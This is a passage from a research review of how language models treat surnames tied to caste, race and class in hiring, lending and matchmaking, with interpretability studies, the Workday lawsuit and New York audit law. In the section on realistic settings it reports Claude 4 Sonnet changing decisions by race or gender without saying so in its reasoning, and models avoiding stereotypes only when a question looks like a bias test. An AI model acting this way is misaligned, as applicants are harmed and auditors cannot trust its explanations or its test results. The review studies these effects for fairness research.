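The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, models that saw only a surname readily linked elite names with high status, but the surname had little or no influence when the models also had evidence about the individual. Pataranutaporn and colleagues emphasized the first result more, while Abdullah X emphasized the second.

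The American and Thai study bases its claim that bias survives credentials on ratings of intelligence, whereas the Chilean study, once the model had evidence, measured the score that would decide the outcome. A model could rate an applicant with an aristocratic Thai surname as slightly more intelligent and still give them the same hiring score as others with the same credentials.

The choice of model may matter too. GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the eight models in the Chilean study, often failed to pick the better of two similar candidates in the tests by Castleman and colleagues. A model that makes less use of qualifications might rely more on names. But three of the eight newer models, Qwen 3.7 Max, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.4 Nano, also followed the official ranking fairly loosely, and none of them clearly favoured elite surnames.

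The studies also used different comparison groups. The American and Thai study used very common surnames as its reference group, so some of the apparent effect of status could be an effect of rarity. The misspelt common surnames are a partial check because hardly anyone has them, but a misspelling may look like an error. The Chilean study used real rare surnames, but its decision effects were close to zero even when the comparison was with common surnames, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

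Differences between the two countries' surnames could also explain part of the gap. A Thai legacy surname can identify a single family, whereas an elite Chilean surname indicates a social class. To separate these explanations, researchers could test GPT-4o-mini on the Chilean profiles and the newer models on the Thai surnames with full résumés. If only GPT-4o-mini favoured elite surnames in both countries, the model would be the likely reason. If every model favoured only the Thai ones, the surnames would be the more likely reason.

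### Caste surnames on résumés

Indian surnames can disadvantage people as well as favour them. Most of the tests concern the Scheduled Castes (also known as Dalits), whom Hindu society once treated as untouchable, and the Scheduled Tribes, India's indigenous peoples. The constitution gives both groups protected status.

*Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that caste surnames affect a model's decisions. Zaveri and Shah tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using 48 résumés they wrote for an engineering job. They also collected 270 surnames, with 90 from the Scheduled Castes, 90 from the Scheduled Tribes and 90 from all other groups combined. In each of 1,000 rounds, the model had to choose three of 12 résumés. The names on the résumés were randomly assigned, with four from each of the three groups.

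If caste made no difference, applicants from outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes would get a third of the places. GPT-3.5 gave them 84% and GPT-4 gave them 64%. In a single round, each of these applicants had a 63% chance of being one of GPT-3.5's three choices, compared with 6% for an applicant from a Scheduled Caste or Tribe. With GPT-4, the chances were 48% and 13.5%. Because the names were assigned at random, differences between the résumés can't explain a gap this large.

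The prompt described the job as having "open ended requirements", which gave the models little besides the surnames to distinguish one engineer from another. The models may also have chosen surnames that appeared more often in their training text. When Zaveri and Shah asked the same models to invent names for workers in various occupations, at most 4% of the surnames came from the Scheduled Castes and at most 1% from the Scheduled Tribes, though these groups make up about 18% and 16% of India's workforce. A control group of rare upper-caste surnames could help separate the effect of caste from that of familiarity, although the rejected applicant loses the place in either case.

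Zaveri and Shah also asked the models to invent a job and an income for people with 150 of these surnames. GPT-3.5 gave 74% of people from the other groups a job that needs more than 13 years of education, such as a professional or managerial one. It gave such jobs to only 2% of people with Scheduled Tribe surnames, and gave none of them an income above 50,000 rupees a month. GPT-4's answers were less extreme. The pattern was similar with the names of 6,077 real MBA graduates of a leading Indian business school.

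In this study, unlike in the Chilean one, biased associations came with biased decisions. GPT-3.5 had both the stronger stereotypes and the more lopsided shortlists. But the study covered only two models, both old and from the same company. The difference between the studies could also come from the task, since the Chilean profiles came with clear criteria and the engineering job did not.

The bias was much smaller when the researchers first showed the models three résumés of people the firm had supposedly hired, one from each caste group. The share of places that went to the other groups fell to 43% with GPT-3.5 and 37% with GPT-4. This may have worked because the models learned what a good engineer looks like, or because they copied the caste mix of the examples. If they copied the mix, a firm whose previous hires were all upper-caste would make the bias worse by using them as examples.

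### Two studies that found no significant effect

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had language models score transcripts of job interviews with 100 Indian and 100 British job seekers. They then gave the Indian transcripts names that suggested different genders, castes and regions. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the scores.

A transcript gives the model much more evidence than a surname does, so this non-significant result fits the pattern in the other studies. It doesn't show that the effect was negligible. That would require an equivalence test, and 100 transcripts might be too few to detect a small effect.

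The models consistently scored the Indian transcripts lower than the British ones, even with no names on them. The researchers linked the gap to features of the language, such as sentence complexity and range of vocabulary. Removing names would not reduce the gap. But the two groups gave different answers, so the gap alone can't show whether the models were unfair to Indian speakers or the British answers were better.

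The other study, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), is more recent and closer to the shortlisting test. The researchers wrote 210 résumés for 14 Indian jobs, ranging from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. They made 80 versions of each, pairing male and female first names with surnames that census data linked either to the Scheduled Castes and Tribes or to other groups. Four models from different developers scored the résumés from 0 to 100. Across all four models, the surname's caste category had no significant effect on scores or shortlisting.

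Individual scores could still differ greatly. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same IT résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and only Nadar was in the protected category. DeepSeek's model gave 30 to a surgeon named Rahul Damor, whose surname was also in the protected category, and 70 to one named Rahul Tiwari, whose surname was not. But Nvidia's Nemotron gave Sneha Yadav 78 and Sneha Jha 55 for a senior legal job, although the researchers had put Yadav in the protected category. In all three cases, the two names had received equal scores on a complete résumé, and the scores diverged only after the researchers removed some required qualifications.

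Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results. If every model scored every version, there were 67,200 scores, so some extreme pairs were bound to occur. Some of the gaps could also be random variation between requests. Still, the examples suggest that scores are least stable for applicants who narrowly miss the requirements, for whom a few points can decide the outcome.

Differences in the models or the tasks could explain why Zaveri and Shah found a large bias and Roy and colleagues found none. The later models may be less biased, and GPT-4 was already less biased than GPT-3.5. Roy and colleagues also had models score one résumé at a time against a list of required qualifications, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose three of 12 similar résumés with no clear criteria. When résumés are that similar, a slight preference for familiar surnames can determine which ones are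 chosen. Giving the newer models the 12-résumé task would show whether the model or the task made the difference.

### Surnames and caste stereotypes

Other researchers have tested what models associate with caste surnames without asking for a decision. One part of *DECASTE* by Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues (2025) gave models two Indian names and a shuffled list of words, and asked them to assign each word to one of the two people. The words reflected stereotypes about work, education, politics and culture. A score of 1 means the model assigned every word according to the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time.

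The nine models scored between 0.30 and 0.72 when one name came from a dominant caste and the other from an oppressed one. GPT-4o had the highest score, which corresponds to placing roughly 86% of the words according to the stereotype. Scores were much lower, at 0.10 to 0.36, when both names came from dominant castes.

GPT-4o's score may be inflated because ChatGPT-4o also wrote the first draft of the word lists. The researchers checked the lists against published work, but a model will naturally reproduce stereotypes that it generated itself. The task also forced the models to choose, as the Chilean association test did. A model that pairs "priest" with a Brahmin surname when forced to choose might still rate a résumé the same whatever the surname.

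The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* describes a smaller audit in which Grok, Gemini and Claude supplied surnames themselves when completing sentences about jobs. For the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three chose surnames associated with dominant castes, such as Sharma. For someone doing manual scavenging, the outlawed practice of clearing human waste by hand, Grok suggested Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname is historically tied to communities forced into that work. Gemini and Claude suggested Kabir Verma and Ramesh Kumar.

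The audit gives examples without counts, so it can't show how often this happens. Its comparison of two invented entrepreneurs is also imperfect because their first names differed as well as their surnames. Gemini described Sunita Kamble as the founder of a sustainable packaging company and Meena Sharma as the founder of a health technology firm with venture capital. Both women were successful, but in different ways, and a test that only counted prestigious jobs would have missed the difference.

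### Tests that state the caste

Some of the largest reported caste effects come from tests that tell the model a person's caste. These tests are weaker evidence of how surnames affect decisions, because a model may not recognise a surname or may give it less weight than an explicit label. In the mortgage audit by Bowen and colleagues, names had a seventh to a third as much effect as stated race. Nobody has made the same comparison for caste, so it would be risky to assume that a surname has the full effect of a label.

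In the second part of *DECASTE*, models wrote short descriptions of two people whose castes were stated, then decided which person should do which task. Two of the nine models refused to write the descriptions. The other seven scored between 0.48 and 0.74 when one person came from a dominant caste and the other from an oppressed one. GPT-4o scored 0.74, close to its 0.72 with surnames. This might mean that it got nearly as much information about caste from surnames as from labels, but the two tasks were too different to be sure.

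*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested advice about money, which is closer to a real decision. In its 39,150 prompts, Indian technology workers asked what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge a client. When prompts differed only in one stated detail about the worker or the client, the answers differed by 20.2% on average across nine models. A gap of that size is like telling one graduate to expect 900,000 rupees a year and another 1.1 million.

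This figure averages differences across six characteristics: caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and whether someone lives in a city or a village. It therefore does not measure the effect of caste alone, and for most models, living in a city or a village had the largest effect. The average also ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation in the answers would push it above zero even for an unbiased model.

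Nair and colleagues checked separately whether the models kept ranking the same groups higher. They used a measure that is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. In English, the highest average for any model was 0.274. The rankings agreed more than they would by chance, but a large part of the 20.2% comes from differences that change direction from one question to the next. Sarvam 105B, developed in India, had the largest average gap, at 37.9%, but one of the least consistent rankings.

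The clearest caste hierarchy appeared in a test about marriage. *Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) took 200 anonymised profiles from an Indian matchmaking site and varied the stated caste and income. Five models rated each person as a match from the viewpoint of a prospective bride or groom, whose caste the prompt also stated. Same-caste matches scored up to about 30% higher than inter-caste matches. Ratings generally fell as the distance between the two castes grew, and Dalits faced an additional penalty.

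The prompt described the bride or groom as coming from a traditional family and asked, among other things, how socially acceptable the match would be. A 2012 survey found that only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, so a low rating for such a match may accurately predict what a traditional family would think. Naik and colleagues accept that the ratings depend on the viewpoint in the prompt and aren't the models' own preferences. The ratings would still do harm if a matchmaking service used them to decide which profiles to show. Researchers could test whether a model separates castes without being asked to think like a traditional family by having it rank the same profiles for someone who had said nothing about caste or family.

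## What models infer from names but do not show in their answers

A model might give the same score to applicants with different caste surnames because it doesn't recognise the surnames, or because it recognises them but doesn't use them. Recent models are good at recognising names, so the first explanation is often wrong.

### Recognising race, caste and sect

Dasanaike reported in January 2026 that language models could identify the race of American voters more accurately than BISG, the method that estimates race from a surname and an address. On the main Florida sample, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.8% of voters right and BISG got 68.2%. On a sample of 300 Florida voters, Gemini got 84.7% right and BISG got 79.8%. The paper compares the highest model accuracy, 84.7%, with BISG's 68.2%, but those figures come from different samples.

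Gemini also had more information than BISG, because it was given each voter's first and middle names as well as the surname and county. When Gemini had only the surname and county, as BISG did, its accuracy was 76.0%. In October, Dasanaike (2026) gave BISG the first and middle names too, which raised its accuracy to 78.0% (*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*). With equal information, Gemini's lead is about six to eight percentage points instead of sixteen.

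Of the 35 models that Dasanaike compared in four southern states, 30 beat ordinary BISG in every state. When the models did as little reasoning as possible, only Gemini 3.8 Flash also beat the version of BISG that includes first and middle names in all four states. More reasoning sometimes made results much worse. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned at length, it labelled 91% of voters White and its accuracy fell from 73% to 33%.

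The models' advantage over BISG held in Alabama and South Carolina, which have never posted their voter files publicly, and the models remained accurate on invented names. This suggests that they had not simply memorised voter records available online.

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) needs official tables of surnames by group, so it can't infer caste or religious sect in most countries. The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash inferred people's groups from their names.

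| What the model had to identify | Accuracy | Accuracy from always guessing one group |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanese voters' religious sect (seven sects) | 66.5% | 14% |
| Whether Indian legislators in reserved seats were from a Scheduled Caste or a Scheduled Tribe | 99.2% | about 64% |
| Caste category of landowners in Bihar (four categories) | 75.3% | 25% |
| Caste category of village heads in Rajasthan (four categories) | 57.7% | 25% |

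Accuracy depends on how much the groups' names differ. Gemini identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. Surnames such as Paswan often reveal caste in Bihar, but names in Rajasthan often don't. The 99.2% for legislators is weaker evidence that the model can infer identity from names, because legislators are public figures who may appear in its training data.

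### How a name becomes numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. It then passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers, partly by copying information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the model processes a loan file, the list for the last token ends up containing traces of everything before it, including the applicant's name. The model uses that list to choose its answer.

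To see what a name contributes, researchers run two files that differ only in the name and subtract one list from the other at each layer. In a single pair, the difference could reflect anything about the two names, such as their spelling. Averaging over many pairs of Black-associated and White-associated names cancels out most of these quirks and leaves what the names in each group have in common. The size of this racial signal is the length of the average difference:

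‖μ‖ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

μ₁ is the average difference in the first number on the list, μ₂ is the average difference in the second, and so on. If a model used only two numbers, and their average differences were 3 and 4, the signal would have a length of 5.

Names associated with the same race can also be alike in whether a model receives them whole or in pieces, which has little to do with what the names suggest about people. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined how 12 tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, handle first names. Among fairly common names, 47.2% of White-associated ones were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 17.6% of Black-associated ones. Tokenisers split other names into pieces that models have to combine, such as "Emi" and "lee" for Emilee. Differences in how common or long the names were did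 not fully explain the gap.

Nayeem and Rafiei paired names that a model processes as a single token with names it splits into several. The names in each pair had the same racial and gender associations and were about equally common, but they still differed in how strongly they shifted the model's internal representations towards qualities such as competence or trustworthiness. A name-swap audit that compares Black and White names may therefore partly measure the effects of how the model splits them. The difference might instead come from how often each name appeared in the training text, which the researchers couldn't determine.

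Information about ethnicity is also spread across many of a model's internal units. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, searched three open models for individual units that respond to race and ethnicity. One unit in Llama 3.1 was linked to Chinese surnames such as Huang and Wang, and others were linked to countries, languages or names of groups. Reversing the effect of selected units changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias in place.

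### Equal approvals, different numbers

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for a racial signal inside a model that treated applicants equally. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one applicant had a Black-associated name and the other a White-associated name.

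Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27% of the applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It gave different decisions in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. The approval rates were therefore close because the model rarely changed its decision with the name, whereas in some of the hiring audits many opposite effects cancelled out.

The length of the racial signal inside the model grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it before answering, but the lengths alone are weak evidence for this. The signal was about 1% of the size of the full list of numbers the model computes at each layer, both halfway through and near the end, so much of its later growth came from all the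 numbers getting larger. The final drop may partly reflect the routine rescaling that models of this kind apply just before they answer.

The researchers got better evidence by artificially strengthening the signal. They multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the model's internal values while the model processed 32 approved applications with White names. Adding the strongest version in the layers around the middle of the model turned almost all the approvals into denials.

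This suggests that the model links the signal to loan decisions, but not that an ordinary name comes close to changing one. The signal is normally about 1% of the size of the full list, so multiplying it by 40 produces a change about 40% as large as the list.

The effect in Gemma was one-sided, as pushing denied applications with Black names towards the White average produced few approvals. This may be partly because the denied applicants had worse finances, which made them harder to get approved. But in Qwen 2.5 14B, which received the same kind of applications, the push mainly changed decisions for applicants with Black names. Llama 3.1 8B also treated the two groups equally and contained a growing racial signal, but strengthening that signal made its answers incoherent instead of reliably changing its decisions.

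A placebo test repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, which is good evidence that the original signal reflects race and not just any difference between names. Adding the same-race difference also changed far fewer decisions, but this is weaker evidence because both differences were multiplied by the same factor, so the smaller one was also a smaller intervention. A fairer placebo test would first scale the same-race difference to the size of the racial signal.

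Tripathy and Buckmann also showed that someone who wanted to could undo Gemma's equal treatment of the two groups.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a similar mismatch in hiring. They built a measure of expertise by comparing a model's internal numbers for sentences about long experience with those for sentences about being a beginner. They then gave three open models 111 IT résumés under names that signalled different races and genders. The names shifted the expertise measure, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

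The measure captures something that affects Gemma 2 9B's hiring decisions. Pushing the model's internal numbers away from expertise cut the share of candidates it would hire from 78.4% to 52.7%. In Llama 3 8B, however, rejected candidates often scored higher for expertise than accepted ones, so a name that raises or lowers the score in that model doesn't necessarily help or hurt the applicant.

### Gaps that appear in realistic settings

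Hidden associations are more worrying if an ordinary change to the task can bring out a gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this by changing the names on real IT résumés and asking models whom to interview. They averaged their results over four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gaps were close to zero.

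The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. When the company was Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in interview rates in any setting was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

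The gaps were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting those phrases left the gaps about the same.

The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, yet neither appeared in its reasoning. An employer could not have detected this by reading the explanations.

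Fairness instructions have also had mixed results with newer models. When Nair and colleagues tested models' advice about pay and prices in India, a fairness instruction usually reduced the gaps between groups but increased them for some models.

One possible explanation is that models have learned to be careful when a question looks like a test of bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini avoided stereotypes in questions that resembled such tests but did so much less in other tasks. Grok 4.1, which rarely refused to answer, gave stereotyped answers throughout. Such caution might explain why realistic details bring out gaps, but not why those gaps favour Black candidates and women. Ordinary stereotypes about skill would more likely disadvantage Black candidates.

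Post-training might create this preference instead of hiding an older bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, with candidates' race, gender and disability stated explicitly. After post-training, models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten models tested both before and after post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold.

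That increase started from a low base, because little in the application affected the models' decisions before post-training. Post-training also made those decisions about three to four and a half times as sensitive to qualifications, so the influence of race and gender grew only somewhat faster than the influence of relevant facts.

### Editing the signal out

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal numbers. They first found the direction in which the numbers differ between Black and White people, using invented scenarios unrelated to the résumés. Then they moved every applicant to the same point along that direction:

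v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the model's list of numbers, u is the racial direction, with length 1, v·u is how far v points in that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on that scale. If files with Black names averaged 10 and files with White names averaged 4, the edit would set every file to 7 and leave the parts of v at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers made the same edit for gender and applied both edits at every layer and every token.

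In the four edited open models, the gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked when résumés had no names but mentioned a college, such as historically Black Morehouse or mostly White Emory. Before the edit, the models had favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges.

The edit slightly lowered accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

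An earlier edit to loan decisions was less effective. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models from 2024 and found that they treated Black and White applicants differently when the prompt stated their race. Their edit reduced the gaps by 33% on average and 70% at most. Gemma 3's equal approvals may therefore reflect newer training, or prompts that contained names instead of stated race.

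Only someone with access to a model's internal numbers can make such an edit, so an employer that rents a commercial model would depend on the developer to make it. The developer would also need to know which associations to look for. An edit to the direction that distinguishes Black from White Americans probably wouldn't remove the effect of a caste surname or an aristocratic Chilean one.

### Is unused knowledge harmful?

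Tripathy and Buckmann argue that regulators shouldn't rely on outputs alone, because a model that treats applicants equally in an audit may still contain associations that could affect later decisions. They propose testing the model's internal numbers as well. The hiring experiments partly support this argument, because models that seemed fair with a simple prompt developed gaps between applicants when the prompt mentioned a real company. But the experiments don't show that measuring the models' internal associations beforehand would have predicted those gaps.

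Much of the information that models hold about names is true and useful. For example, a model needs the information that Paswan is usually a Dalit surname to interpret many Indian news stories fully. The same information can help expose discrimination. Dasanaike found that, in three states, a language model's bias towards labelling Black voters in wealthy areas as White was only about half as large as BISG's. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should erase such information, since doing so might make models worse at legitimate tasks.

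We don't usually blame a recruiter for knowing what a surname suggests if it doesn't affect whom they hire. By that standard, there was nothing wrong with the models linking elite Chilean surnames to prestigious schools, since they scored applicants the same regardless of surname.

Inferring a group from a name is different from associating that group with being a bad borrower or a weak employee. The inference has many legitimate uses, but it's hard to think of a legitimate use for the association in a loan decision. Gemma 3 seems to have had some association of this kind, because strengthening the Black signal led to denials, although the signal was made far stronger than a real name would make it.

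Removing a name's influence on a model's decisions doesn't require erasing everything the model has learned about the name. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to stop race and gender from affecting hiring decisions. An employer could use an edited model for screening and an ordinary one for other work.

To find out whether internal tests are worth the effort, researchers could measure the hidden association in many models that pass a simple audit, then give those models more realistic applications. If the models with stronger associations showed larger gaps, internal tests would give employers a useful warning. Otherwise, auditors would do better to focus on testing with more realistic applications.

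## Name effects in systems in use, and the law that covers them

Researchers know far less about how names affect the screening products employers buy than about how they affect general-purpose language models. Aylin Caliskan, who co-wrote one of the first audits, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get because it is so sensitive.

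The information is also scattered. The vendor has the software and its own test results, each employer has its applicants' records, and the applicant has at most a rejection e-mail. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, says there has been little litigation over these tools, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when employers use them.

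### How many employers use AI

The same report cites numerous unnamed surveys in which more than 80% of US employers and virtually all Fortune 500 companies use AI tools in hiring. *Hidden in Code* (Rubin, 2026) puts the share at 82% of companies in 2024. These figures can hardly describe all employers, since most American firms have fewer than ten employees and seldom hire. They are more plausible for large companies. Using AI in hiring can also mean using it to write advertisements or schedule interviews, so the share of employers that let it score applicants is presumably lower.

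Court filings about Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, give some idea of the difference between how many employers have such software and how many use its AI features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to the company, more than 11,500 organisations use its software. The plaintiffs suing Workday described applying to about 600 employers, and by the company's account only 112 of these, less than a fifth, had switched on one of the disputed AI features. The number of people affected could still be huge, since the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024.

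### Jared and lacrosse

The best-known story about names in a commercial hiring tool concerns a first name. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023), a résumé-screening tool identified being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two best predictors of job performance. OnLabor's *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination?* treats the case as an example of an algorithm that selected for affluence.

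The story comes from an article by Dave Gershgorn that the news site Quartz published in October 2018. His source was Mark Girouard, an American employment lawyer whose client was thinking of buying the tool. The client wanted to know what the algorithm looked for, and decided not to use the tool after an audit identified the name Jared and lacrosse.

The story rests on one lawyer's account of what a client learned about a vendor's product. Girouard spoke under his own name and was close to the events, which makes his account somewhat more credible. But the article named neither the client nor the vendor, and it included no data from the audit. Later retellings add no evidence. The story also doesn't show that the tool ever rejected anyone for not being called Jared.

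If the account is accurate, the result could still have been a fluke. Suppose a company has 200 employees, 40 of them top performers, and an algorithm examines 300 traits, each shared by three employees, such as a first name, a school or a sport. If a trait is unrelated to performance, the chance that all three people who share it are top performers is 40/200 × 39/199 × 38/198, or about 0.75%, so about two of 300 such traits will look like perfect predictors by luck. The vendor could have checked for this by testing the algorithm on employees it hadn't been trained on. An algorithm that learned such a fluke would still favour people from families likely to choose the name Jared and pay for lacrosse.

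### The Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) relays the main allegations from Reuters. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools, and every application failed. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person had reviewed the application. They also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race. (Karvonen and Marks found that language models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, but they didn't test Workday's software.)

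One of the tools disputed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials and compares them. The court's 2025 order lists the results an employer can see, including "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". If the tool compares only skills, a name can have little effect on the result. The plaintiffs allege that another tool learns which applicants an employer tends to disfavour and then recommends similar people less often. If so, it would be a commercial example of the feedback loop in which a model copies past recruiters.

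The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the plaintiffs argue that its tools have a disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others. On 22 June 2026 she mostly refused to dismiss the latest version of the lawsuit. Workday had argued that California's anti-discrimination law didn't protect nonresidents who applied for jobs outside the state. Lin held that the law could apply because Workday had allegedly designed and run the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that under this law Workday is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

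Workday replied that the claims were false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. It said its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". This doesn't fully answer the plaintiffs, because a qualification can also indicate a protected trait. In the same ruling, Lin let one plaintiff argue that the software can screen people out through proxies for illness, such as gaps in employment.

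A name could be a proxy for race in the same way, but the lawsuit doesn't make that argument. Its claims concern race, sex, age and disability. The race claim covers only Black applicants, because Lin dismissed a claim about Asian Americans that one plaintiff had added without permission.

The case is also unlikely to reveal much about names. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a magistrate judge's May 2026 ruling on which evidence Workday had to hand over. Workday could withhold its own bias tests, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. It also didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand that data from them, though some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge treated the plaintiffs' request for applicants'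 names as moot, because the plaintiffs had said elsewhere that they didn't need them. Without names, nobody can check whether applicants with similar qualifications but different surnames fared differently.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November, saying that the proposed classes could include millions of people who had applied to hundreds of employers, each with its own settings. It also asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, arguing that for most of them there was no evidence that its AI had scored them. A hearing on both questions is due on 9 March 2027. The court hasn't yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

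Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that had enabled the disputed features and from those that hadn't. This is weak evidence for Workday, because most applications end that way with or without AI; by the plaintiffs' figures, there were about 13 applications for every job offer in 2024. A useful comparison would show how often similar applicants advanced at each kind of employer.

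### What New York's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish some of this information. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of these. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

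An impact ratio can't show whether names affected a tool's selections. Suppose a tool ignores names and selects 30% of White applicants and 24% of Black applicants, because the White applicants happened to have more of the required experience. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 24/30, or 0.80. A second tool, used at another firm, marks down applicants with Black-sounding names. The Black applicants there were better qualified than the White applicants, and 33% of them would have been selected without the penalty. The penalty reduces this to 30%, the same rate as for White applicants. The impact ratio is then 1.00, so the tool that penalises names gets the better audit result.

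The broad categories also hide most of the surname differences this report covers. Applicants with Brahmin and Dalit surnames both count as Asian, so a tool could reject every Dalit and still have a normal ratio for Asians. Applicants with elite Chilean and Mapuche surnames may both count as Hispanic, and a Cabot and a Clark may both count as White. The city doesn't let auditors guess people's race from other information, which rules out the surname-based estimates that American regulators have used in lending. This avoids the errors in those estimates, but the audits leave out applicants who didn't state their race.

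A name-swap audit could show whether names affect the tool's results, but the law doesn't require one. The law also doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Enforcement has been weak too. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day and mentions the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so an employer with no audit may have no such tool, may think the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law.

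### Do people overrule a biased recommendation?

Most employers say that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without a person reviewing them. Whether human review protects applicants depends on how readily the reviewer disagrees with the software.

To test this, the researchers recruited 528 Americans online and had them screen applicants for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each of 1,526 scenarios, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men to interview. Two of the men were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the study. The researchers created the supposed AI recommendations themselves, so they could control how biased the recommendations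 were.

Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when the AI gave no recommendations or neutral ones. When it favoured either group, participants favoured that group too. In the severe condition, where the AI recommended only candidates of one race, participants followed its recommendations about 90% of the time.

That figure measures how often the favoured group got more than half of the three places, not its share of the places. If nobody picked the unqualified man, one group always got two places and the other got one. Each member of a group favoured 90% of the time would then have a 95% chance of an interview, compared with 55% for members of the other group, which is still a big gap between equally qualified people.

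The experiment probably overstates how much an experienced recruiter would defer to the AI. The participants had nothing at stake, and since the four main candidates were equally good, they could follow the AI without choosing a worse one. A recruiter might object if the software recommended someone clearly worse. But names seem to affect language models most when candidates are close, and a reviewer then has little reason to overrule the software.

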